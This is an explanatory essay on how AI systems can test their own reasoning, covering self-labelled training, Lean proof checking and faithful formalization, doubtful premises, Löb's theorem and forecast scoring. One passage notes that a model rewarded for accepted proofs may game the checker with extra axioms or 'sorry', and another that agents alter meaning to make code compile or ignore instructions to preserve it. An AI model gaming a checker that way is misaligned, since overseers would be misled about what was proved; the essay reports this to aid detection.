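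Training on majority votes improved the model's individual answers. On the hardest test problems, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 18.5% to 37.4%. The original majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems, and training corrected it on 13. Training also made the majority answer wrong on three of the 68 problems where it had been right. So the model didn't improve only by repeating its old majority answers more often.

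### When a model should learn from its own answers

These findings are compatible because the experiments differed in ways that Proposition 2 suggests are important. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps, using 256 questions per step from a set of 29,000, so the model saw few if any questions twice. Rahman and colleagues used 64 questions per step from a set of 1,024. By step 500, when their model collapsed, it had seen each question about 31 times. Repetition lets the same errors accumulate. Once a model starts to answer "0" to several unrelated questions, its errors on them do share a direction, because the same change to the model produces all of them.

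Self-generated labels are therefore most likely to help when a model makes different mistakes on different questions, and when each training step covers many varied questions that the model hasn't seen often. The labels should also come from the current version of the model. When Wilson and colleagues used the original model's majority answers at step 20, the labels were almost as accurate as the current model's but delivered 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current model's.

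A model's earlier training also affects how well it learns from its own answers. Rahman and colleagues replaced some gold labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at maths and science when 70% of the labels were wrong, while Llama models did clearly worse once half were wrong. The Llama models often reached right answers through reasoning that didn't support them. After the researchers trained a Llama model on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, it could also learn from majority votes.

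Training on self-generated labels entrenches errors when a model makes the same mistake on many questions. Suppose the factory's model has learned from its manuals to attribute every hot bearing to misalignment. It then gives every report on a bearing that lacked grease the same wrong label, and training on more of these reports strengthens the error. ICM wouldn't necessarily help, because "hot bearing means misaligned shaft" is a simple pattern that makes the labels easy to predict from one another. ICM's score of 90.9% on common misconceptions does show that a model can often distinguish a popular error from the truth. But those misconceptions are well documented, and Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that the Llama models had seen the test questions in pretraining. The model's training data may contain no correction for a mistake found only in the factory's manuals.

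A system could detect its crudest failures without an answer key, such as answering "0" to every question or giving a final answer that differs from the 68.4 grams its reasoning reached. But it can't tell from its own answers whether its errors lean in one direction, because identifying an error requires the correct label. A model that attributes every hot bearing to misalignment would give the same answers whether misalignment had caused all of those faults or only half.

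A modest number of gold labels could settle the question. Wilson and colleagues compared update directions using 151 to 636 questions per model. The factory could start with something simpler, by having engineers inspect 100 randomly chosen machines before it trained the model on its own diagnoses. Suppose 30 of the diagnoses are wrong. If the model mistook a lack of grease for misalignment in 25 of those, training would probably spread the mistake, but training is more likely to help if the 30 errors involve 20 different confusions. The factory would have to repeat the inspection during training, because the model that ended up answering "0" had improved at first.

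## Formal validity: what a checked proof guarantees

A machine can test an argument for formal validity without gold labels. It can check that each step follows from earlier ones without knowing whether the conclusion is true.

### Valid and sound arguments

Suppose the factory's model argues as follows:

1. Every overheated bearing comes from a misaligned shaft.
2. Pump 3 had an overheated bearing.
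3. Therefore pump 3 had a misaligned shaft.

This argument is valid, because any argument of this form with true premises has a true conclusion, whatever its subject. But premise 1 is false, since a lack of grease also makes bearings overheat. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion must be true. The model's argument is unsound, so pump 3's shaft may or may not have been misaligned.

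Validity is the extreme case of what Goldman called conditional reliability, in which the conclusion is true every time the premises are, not just most of the time. So if the conclusion turns out to be false, for example because engineers find that pump 3's shaft was straight, at least one of the premises must be false.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that accepts an argument written in a formal language only if every step follows by fixed rules. AI developers mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in the early 2010s.

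In Lean, a statement is a type of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean checks a proof by confirming that every function in it receives the type of input it takes.

De Moura's slides, *Lean*, give a small example. A number *n* is odd if there is a number *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1, so a proof that 3 is odd has to supply a *k*. Lean accepts *k* = 1 and rejects *k* = 2, which would require 3 to equal 5.

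Most of Lean's code helps people and AI models write proofs, for example by filling in steps they have left out. Nobody has to trust that code, because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the finished proof. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or on any knowledge of its subject, whether that is prime numbers or bearings.

The other standards offer no comparable check. Measuring reliability requires knowing which past inferences were correct, and testing a prediction requires observing the outcome. Even consistency is harder to test, since Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every set of formal statements, whether it contains a contradiction. A proof checker only has to verify the steps, because whoever wrote the proof has already found them.

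A proof checker rejects many good arguments, because a single missing step is enough to fail, but it accepts almost no invalid ones. Those it does accept get through because of bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had some bugs, but that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two language models trained on the same manuals don't offer that kind of independence.

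The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and suggests that malicious ones may call for extra checks. A model trained with rewards for accepted proofs might produce misleading ones without intending to deceive.

The simplest trick is to add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms and a placeholder called "sorry", which lets authors leave a gap to fill in later. The axiom behind "sorry" can be used to prove anything, according to Lean's documentation. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on, so anyone can check for ones that shouldn't be there.

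### Proofs that nobody has read

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13 × 13 grid, each formula has more than six billion terms when written out. The determinant can still be calculated quickly, but the proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the grid.

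Both proofs have Lean versions, and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." According to the same documentation, Lean checks the statements in the formal files but not whether they capture what the paper claims. The lack of human review therefore matters more for that match than for the logical steps, where it matters little because the checkers have covered them.

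The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows how to deal with this. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. A week earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* applies them to Alpöge's:

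- Is the formal statement the right one? Alpöge used a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean accepts it without errors? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
- Does it prove exactly that statement? A separate tool confirmed that it does.
- Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Every kernel accepted the proof, which uses only the three standard axioms.

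Programs can answer all of these questions except the one about the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had settled that question beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before there was a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to make it easier to prove.

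Human readers may have very little to check. When Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, it proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The only Lean people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, which is easy to check because it involves just whole numbers and powers. The statement of VP ≠ VNP is harder to check because a reader also has to check the definitions of both classes and of the circuits that compute them.

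A checked proof doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it either. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet.

### When the formal statement means something else

A statement in Lean can mean something that a reader used to ordinary arithmetic wouldn't expect. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. The natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negative numbers, so subtraction on them stops at zero, and 2 − 3 is 0. Division by zero also returns 0. These conventions don't cause contradictions, because Lean's theorems about division require a nonzero divisor where necessary.

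Suppose the factory wants a proof that its ordering rule never leaves it short of bearings. The model writes this as "stock minus demand is never below zero", using natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof, but the statement is provable for any ordering rule, including one that never orders anything. Similarly, if the model defines the average time between failures as running hours divided by failures, a pump that has run 5,000 hours without failing has an average of 0 in Lean, the worst possible figure.

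A statement can also be correct but weaker than the one people wanted. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It described this result as part of a Millennium Prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which doesn't count under the official problem description unless further properties are also proved. Lean can't settle this dispute, because the disagreement is about which theorem would count as a solution, not whether the proof is valid.

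### How often translation goes wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI systems translate mathematical statements into Lean incorrectly. They gave the systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate and did not ask for proofs. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored it at least nine out of ten.

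When a GPT-5.2 agent that could use Lean and search for definitions translated textbook statements, 87.2% of the translations compiled, but only 57.7% met the standard for faithfulness. Three human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the standard, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled didn't state what the textbook did. One translation of a theorem about groups of matrices was wrong because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a similar problem in 19% of translations in a pilot study of graduate-level analysis.

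Lean's error messages helped the agent, but they also made compiling weaker evidence of a faithful translation. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with no tools and with these messages alone:

| | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Compiled but not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| With Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |

The number of faithful translations almost tripled, but the share of compiled translations that failed the standard rose from 17% to 37%. An agent that keeps revising until its code compiles may change the meaning.

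Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced code that compiled for about 95% of the statements, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of their translations of the full set. Other AI reviews of the 54 translations GPT-5.2 had rejected found only four wrong. The number of errors may be higher, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

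A mistranslation that is trivially true is more dangerous than one that is false. If a translation drops a condition and becomes false, nobody can prove it from Lean's standard axioms, so the mistake may come to light when someone tries. For example, *The Faithfulness Gap* discusses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, which is false for the empty set because it has no points. But if a translation becomes trivially true, like the statement about the factory's stock, a proof is easy to find and the mistake can go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues found several such translations, including some that were true by definition.

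### A valid proof of a different argument

Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

The proof factorised the left-hand side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. When asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This shows that the theorem is true, but not that the original proof was correct.

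They found similar differences in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function using four more derivatives of another function than the result controls. The closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker and doesn't confirm the written lemma. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

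Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will stop. That rules out an algorithm that works for every text, but a system could still translate most ordinary texts well.

A more immediate problem for a system that uses Lean to find its own mistakes is that the translation into Lean may correct them. In an evaluation of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about 11 times as high. One reason was that the system fixed some mistakes that would have stopped the code from compiling, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

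### Doubtful premises

A valid argument can also start from premises that are only probably true. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed how much certainty this can cost. If *C* is the conclusion of a valid argument and *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are its premises, then

1 − P(*C*) ≤ (1 − P(*A*₁)) + (1 − P(*A*₂)) + …

If an argument is valid, the probability that its conclusion is false is no greater than the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum.

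Ten premises at 95% each therefore guarantee the conclusion a probability of only 50%:

| Premises at 95% each | Guaranteed probability of the conclusion | Chance that all premises are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% |

Adams's bound is a worst case. The conclusion's probability equals the bound when no two premises can be false together and the conclusion is false whenever any premise is false. Usually the conclusion is more probable, because it could be true for other reasons even if a premise is false. But someone who knows only that the argument is valid and how probable each premise is can't assume a higher probability.

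The steps in informal reasoning may also be wrong. If each step of a 20-step argument has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 82% (0.99²⁰). If the errors aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. An argument with a wrong step can still reach a true conclusion, as the faulty proof about *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 shows, but the wrong step removes the guarantee.

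A proof checker almost eliminates this second source of doubt. If each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the chance that all of them were correct would be about one in 24 million. With a checker, the length hardly matters, and the proof still depends on just three standard axioms besides Lean's own rules. But an argument about the factory keeps needing new premises about pumps, contractors and grease, which a checker can't make more certain.

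### Why diagnoses aren't deductions

No rule of logic leads from "pump tripped, bearing hot, bearing replaced" to "the shaft was misaligned". The model could fix this by adding the premise "If report 17 reads like this, the shaft was misaligned." The argument would then be valid, and Lean would accept it. But adding such a premise makes any inference valid, however bad. If misaligned shafts cause half of the faults behind such reports, the new premise has a 50% chance of being true, so the valid argument supports the diagnosis no better than the original guess did.

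New evidence can also make a diagnosis less probable without contradicting the earlier evidence, whereas adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid. For example, a record that a fitter had just checked the shaft's alignment would make the diagnosis much less probable, even though everything in report 17 would still be true.

Formal checking can still help with parts of a diagnosis. For example, Lean could check the earlier calculation that a report of strong vibration raises the probability of misalignment from 20% to 50%, but it couldn't check whether the figures used in that calculation are correct.

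### Carroll's regress

Since validity is so easy to check, it may seem that a system could at least certify its own logic. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" suggests a difficulty. Carroll's example concerns a triangle, but a pump works just as well. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) If the bearing had this pattern of wear, the shaft was misaligned.
- (B) The bearing had this pattern of wear.

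The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but refuses to conclude Z, that the shaft was misaligned. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, then Z is true. The Tortoise agrees but still doesn't conclude Z. Achilles now needs D, that if A, B and C are true, then Z is true, and so on forever.

The usual lesson is that following a rule is different from accepting a premise that describes it. The step from A and B to Z is built into the program of Lean's kernel, so the kernel doesn't need an axiom that permits it. An extra axiom wouldn't help a program that had no instruction for using it. Any system that reasons must therefore follow some rules without first deriving permission to follow them.

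### Tonk and circular defences of logic

A system can't follow just any rules, though. In "The Runabout Inference-Ticket" (1960), Arthur Prior invented a connective called "tonk", with two rules. From any statement A, you may infer "A tonk B". From "A tonk B", you may infer B. So "pump 3 is running" implies "pump 3 is running tonk every shaft is misaligned", which implies that every shaft is misaligned. A checker with these rules would approve each step, so anyone could prove any statement from any premise.

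Prior argued against the view that the rules for a logical word are enough to give it a meaning and make inferences with it valid. Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that the rules for a new word must not allow new conclusions that don't contain the word. Tonk fails this test because its rules let us infer an unrelated statement about every shaft from one about pump 3. But proving that a rule passes the test requires reasoning that relies on other rules.

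Paul Boghossian argued in "Knowledge of Logic" (2000) that some reliance of this kind is legitimate. The basic rule in Carroll's dialogue is modus ponens, which lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". An argument that modus ponens is valid will probably use modus ponens itself. Boghossian calls such an argument rule-circular because it uses the rule it defends, though it doesn't assume its conclusion as a premise. He thinks it can still justify the conclusion if understanding the word "if" partly consists in being disposed to follow the rule. Thinkers need that disposition to have any thoughts about "if" at all, so they can't be at fault for relying on it before justifying it. Tonk doesn't qualify, because its rules don't give the word a coherent meaning.

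Susan Haack showed in 1976 why a rule-circular argument, one that uses the rule it defends, isn't enough by itself to justify that rule. Her example was affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring A from "if A, then B" and B, as in "if the shaft is misaligned, the bearing runs hot; the bearing is hot; so the shaft is misaligned". This fallacy can be defended in the same circular way. Suppose that "if A, then B" and B are both true. If A is true, then B is true whenever "if A, then B" is. B is true whenever "if A, then B" is, because we have supposed that B is true. So, by affirming the consequent, A is true. If a factory's model habitually made this mistake, it could produce the same argument as a proof that the inference was valid.

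Boghossian's defence therefore depends on his claim about understanding, which Timothy Williamson disputed in 2003. Williamson pointed out that some experts on logic understand "if" but reject modus ponens. Vann McGee, for example, gave an apparent counterexample from the 1980 US presidential election, in which Ronald Reagan, a Republican, led the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and another Republican, John Anderson, was far behind. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But it wasn't reasonable to believe the conclusion that follows by modus ponens, that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would.

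If Boghossian is right, his account explains how a thinker can be justified in using good rules, but it doesn't give a system a way to test whether its rules are good, since a system with bad rules could produce a similar argument.

### Löb's theorem

A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 sets a stricter limit. It applies to any formal system, including Lean, that has mechanically checkable proofs and enough arithmetic to reason about them. Such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P" only for statements P that it can already prove.

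The proof uses a technique from Kurt Gödel to construct a statement L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". In these steps, "provable" means provable in the system itself:

1. Suppose that the system proves "if P is provable, then P".
2. Working inside the system, suppose that L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, because it can check the proof. But L amounts to "if L is provable, then P", so the system can prove P.
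3. P is therefore provable, and by step 1, P follows.
4. The system has now derived P from the supposition that L is provable. It has therefore proved "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L.
5. Since it has proved L, it can prove that L is provable. Together with L, this gives P.

Now let P be a falsehood, such as "0 = 1". If the system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. So a consistent system can't prove that whatever it proves is true. Since 0 isn't equal to 1, that conditional amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the system is consistent. This gives Gödel's result that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

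A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy, but then the stronger system's own trustworthiness is in question. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Such a proof can show that a program follows Lean's rules exactly. But if Lean is consistent, a proof that its rules never lead to a contradiction has to assume something that Lean can't prove.

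A system's proof of its own consistency would not be a reason to trust the system, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. Among systems of the kind Löb considered, only inconsistent ones can prove their own consistency, so if a system produced such a proof, that would be a reason to stop trusting it. Confidence in Lean's rules has to come from elsewhere. Logicians have shown that the rules are consistent if certain strong axioms of set theory are, and mathematicians have worked with such axioms for decades without finding a contradiction.

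## Predictive success: testing inferences against later events

Logic can't settle whether a misaligned shaft caused fault 17, but what happens to the pump next may provide evidence. If misalignment was the cause and the technician replaced the bearing without realigning the shaft, the new bearing should fail early too. Suppose misalignment and a missed greasing are equally likely causes at first, and the new bearing has an 80% chance of failing within three months if the cause was misalignment, but a 10% chance if it was a missed greasing. If the new bearing fails in that time, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the probability of misalignment rises from 50% to 89%. If it lasts, the probability falls to 18%.

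Checks for consistency or validity use only what the model already has, whereas a prediction can be tested against an event the model didn't produce. That event shows whether the prediction was right, but not whether the diagnosis behind it was. Suppose a model misdiagnoses a failed bearing and predicts that the replacement will also fail early. If the real cause was a blocked grease line, the replacement will probably fail just as quickly, and its failure will seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

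Test results also come late, and some conclusions are never tested. If the factory scrapped the pump after the repair, or the technician happened to realign the shaft, the two diagnoses of fault 17 no longer lead to different predictions.

### Scoring each forecast before making the next

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed judging a forecasting method by how well it predicts each event from the ones before. He called this approach prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid, in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, sets out the procedure:

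1. Arrange the events in order.
2. Forecast the next event, using only the outcomes so far.
3. Observe the outcome.
4. Add it to the data and repeat.
5. At the end, compare the whole list of forecasts with the whole list of outcomes.

Suppose the factory fits one new bearing each quarter and forecasts whether it will fail within three months. It uses Laplace's rule of succession. After *r* failures among *n* bearings, the rule sets the probability that the next one fails at (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

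| Bearing | Forecast of failure | Outcome | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Lasts | 0.25 |
| 2 | 33% | Lasts | 0.11 |
| 3 | 25% | Fails | 0.56 |
| 4 | 40% | Lasts | 0.16 |
| 5 | 33% | Lasts | 0.11 |

The average penalty is 0.24. The best constant forecast, 20%, would score 0.16, but identifying it requires seeing all five outcomes first. Dawid calls the rule against this "no peeping".

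Developers often use cross-validation instead. They hide part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and repeat this with a different part hidden. *Prequential Analysis* notes a subtler form of peeping in this method, since two observations can each contribute to the other's forecast. For example, if two bearings from the same bad batch fail, each failure makes the other look predictable, although nobody could have foreseen the earlier one.

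Under Dawid's weak prequential principle, the assessment of a forecasting method depends only on the forecasts it made and on what happened. The assessment ignores how the method might have behaved if events had gone differently, and whether the theory behind the forecasts is true. This makes the standard easy to apply to a language model, whose reasoning may be impossible to follow. But the standard is narrower than reliability, which also covers conditions that haven't arisen yet.

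### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster who always states the base rate, meaning the overall frequency of the event, is calibrated but can't tell one case from another. A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates the two qualities:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that probability. *Calibeating* defines a calibration score the same way. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, so it is high if the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, and it is the same for every forecaster.

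The table applies the formula to the two models compared earlier. Model A gave every fault a probability of 20%, the base rate, while Model B gave some faults 80% and the rest 5%.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Model B's whole advantage comes from resolution. Calibration alone requires no knowledge of the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who partly randomises the forecasts can be practically certain of long-run calibration, whatever the weather.

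A forecasting score therefore needs a baseline. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models, without search access, questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. They compared the models with the base rate, which can be used as a forecast without reading the questions. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after 29 June 2025, the base rate scored 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models, all older than today's, scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than the base rate at 0.234.

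Three of the four Claude models may have seen some of the answers in training, because their listed training data runs past the date the questions began to resolve. This probably doesn't explain the result, since the best score came from the fourth, Opus 4.1, whose data ends in March 2025.

Stricter calibration tests can expose an uninformative forecaster. Suppose 20% of new bearings fail early, but the rate is 50% for those fitted just after an early failure and 12.5% for the rest. A constant forecast of 20% is calibrated over all the bearings, but not over those that follow a failure. Dawid allowed tests on any subset, provided the tester decides whether to include each case before seeing its outcome. He later proved that if two computable forecasting methods with the same information are calibrated on every subset that a computer program could select in this way, their forecasts must converge.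 Passing every such test therefore rules out an uninformative forecast in the long run, though a real test can cover only a few subsets.

### Certain of being calibrated

Dawid proved in 1982 that a consistent forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. In his clearest example of this, a forecaster names a temperature each day that they think the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each result is a fair coin toss, whatever happened before. Suppose the maximum exceeds the stated figure on 80 of the first 100 days. By those probabilities, the chance of at least 80 was below one in a billion, but the chance for day 101 is still 50%.

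The general theorem covers forecasts of any probability, and any subset of days the forecaster selects in advance. Given what the forecaster knows the day before, the expected gap between outcome and forecast is zero. The gaps therefore tend to cancel over time, and the forecaster is certain that the average forecast will approach the observed frequency.

This creates a problem for forecasters who want to learn from a bad record. A forecaster who notices that it rains on only 20% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain might start saying 20% instead. But on Dawid's assumptions the forecaster already knew the record when they chose 30%, so correcting the figure means assigning two probabilities to the same event on the same information. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as they would a program for medical diagnosis, and revise or drop them when they clearly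 fail. He admitted that doing so breaks the rules of consistency.

Joseph Kadane replied that consistency was never meant to ensure accuracy. He also pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite long run, and that nobody could actually assign probabilities in advance to everything they might learn.

Dawid had left open whether any consistent set of probabilities could correct itself and so stay calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. Suppose, for example, that it rains on every day when the forecast is below 50% and on no other days. Then every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this problem because it chooses at random, and the weather can't depend on a random choice that hasn't been made yet.

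### Language models against professional forecasters

Recent language models do well at forecasting real events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest between ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The bots' head-to-head score was −0.26 points per question, where zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

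Four of the professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten, so adding more bots did not make up for including weaker ones.

A good score can also come from copying. ForecastBench, a rolling test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions from prediction markets and shows forecasters the market price, which is roughly the crowd's probability. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from elite human forecasters. But according to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Repeating the price would have produced accurate and informative forecasts, but all of the information would have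 come from the market.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's "grue"

Even a good predictive record covers only past events. In the 18th century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting past patterns to continue. Deduction can't rule out that bots which predicted well all summer will fail all winter, because supposing so involves no contradiction. Arguing that such expectations have succeeded before is circular, because it assumes that past patterns will continue.

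Obeying the laws of probability doesn't guarantee learning from experience either. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) cites a set of initial probabilities, described by Rudolf Carnap, that makes every possible sequence of outcomes equally probable. Suppose the factory's model starts with these probabilities and 1,000 new bearings then fail in a row. The sequence in which bearing 1,001 also fails is still as probable as the one in which it lasts, so the model's forecast stays at 50%, even though its probabilities are consistent.

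Nelson Goodman added a problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Even someone who accepts that patterns continue has to decide which ones. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The record therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colors for every emerald first examined later.

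The problem Goodman illustrated with the artificial word "grue" also arises with ordinary terms. Suppose one model predicts early failure when a report mentions vibration, and another predicts it when a certain contractor installed the pump. If that contractor installed every vibrating pump so far and no others, the two models have identical records. Their predictions will differ the first time a pump installed by someone else vibrates. Goodman's answer was to favour terms that people have often used in successful predictions, such as "green". This explains which patterns people trust, but a sceptic can ask why predictions that use those terms should keep succeeding.

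### Short-term success and long-term claims

The same thing happens with forecasts over different lengths of time. Suppose one model assumes that every bearing has a 1% chance of failing each month. Another assumes that a tenth are defective and have a 10% chance of failing each month, while the rest never fail.

| | Fail within 3 months | Fail within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| All bearings at risk | 3.0% | 70% |
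| One in ten defective | 2.7% | 10% |

The factory would need to watch about 16,000 bearings for three months before the gap between the models reached even two standard errors, yet the models' ten-year forecasts are 60 percentage points apart. So a model could have an excellent record on thousands of short-term questions and still be badly wrong about how many bearings the factory should buy over the next decade.

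Accuracy also tends to fall as the event gets further away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which the best human forecasters predicted events 300 days away as accurately as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. A system can use its short-term record as evidence about longer forecasts only if there is further reason to think the same causes will keep operating. A ten-year forecast takes ten years to test, and the model that made it will be long out of use by then.

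### Reichenbach's defence

Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's point that nobody can prove induction reliable, and tried to show instead that it is the best available bet. His version of induction estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far. If 20% of bearings have failed early, someone using the rule estimates a long-run rate of 20% and revises the figure as more bearings come in. Reichenbach argued that people lose nothing by following this rule, because if the frequency settles down in the long run, the rule will eventually lead to it, and if the frequency never settles, no method can succeed.

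Sterkenburg reviews objections to Reichenbach's argument in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, including that infinitely many other rules would also find the long-run frequency. For example, a rule could add 50 percentage points to the estimate now and shrink this addition towards zero over a million years. Reichenbach's argument gives no reason to avoid such a rule, although it would be useless to anyone alive today.

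The more damaging objection is that prediction can succeed even when the frequency never settles. Suppose a machine makes one good part, then two bad, four good, eight bad and so on. The share of good parts keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict every part. A clairvoyant could do as well even if there were no pattern. Reichenbach answered that an inductive reasoner would notice the clairvoyant's success and expect it to continue, but he never turned this idea into a definite method.

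### Meta-induction

Schurz did so by applying induction to methods instead of events. His meta-inductive forecaster records how well several methods have predicted and averages their current predictions, giving more weight to the more successful methods. The mathematics comes from machine learning, where the standard textbook is *Prediction Learning and Games*, by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi.

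Suppose there are *N* methods and *T* rounds, and that each forecast receives a penalty between 0 and 1, such as the Brier penalty. The weight of each method is

exp(−*η* × its total penalty so far), where *η* = √(8 ln *N* / *T*)

With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, *η* is about 0.136. If one method averages a penalty of 0.20 per round and another 0.25, their totals differ by 10 after 200 rounds, and the better method has about four times the other's weight. After 1,000 rounds the totals differ by 50, and the better method has nearly 900 times the other's weight.

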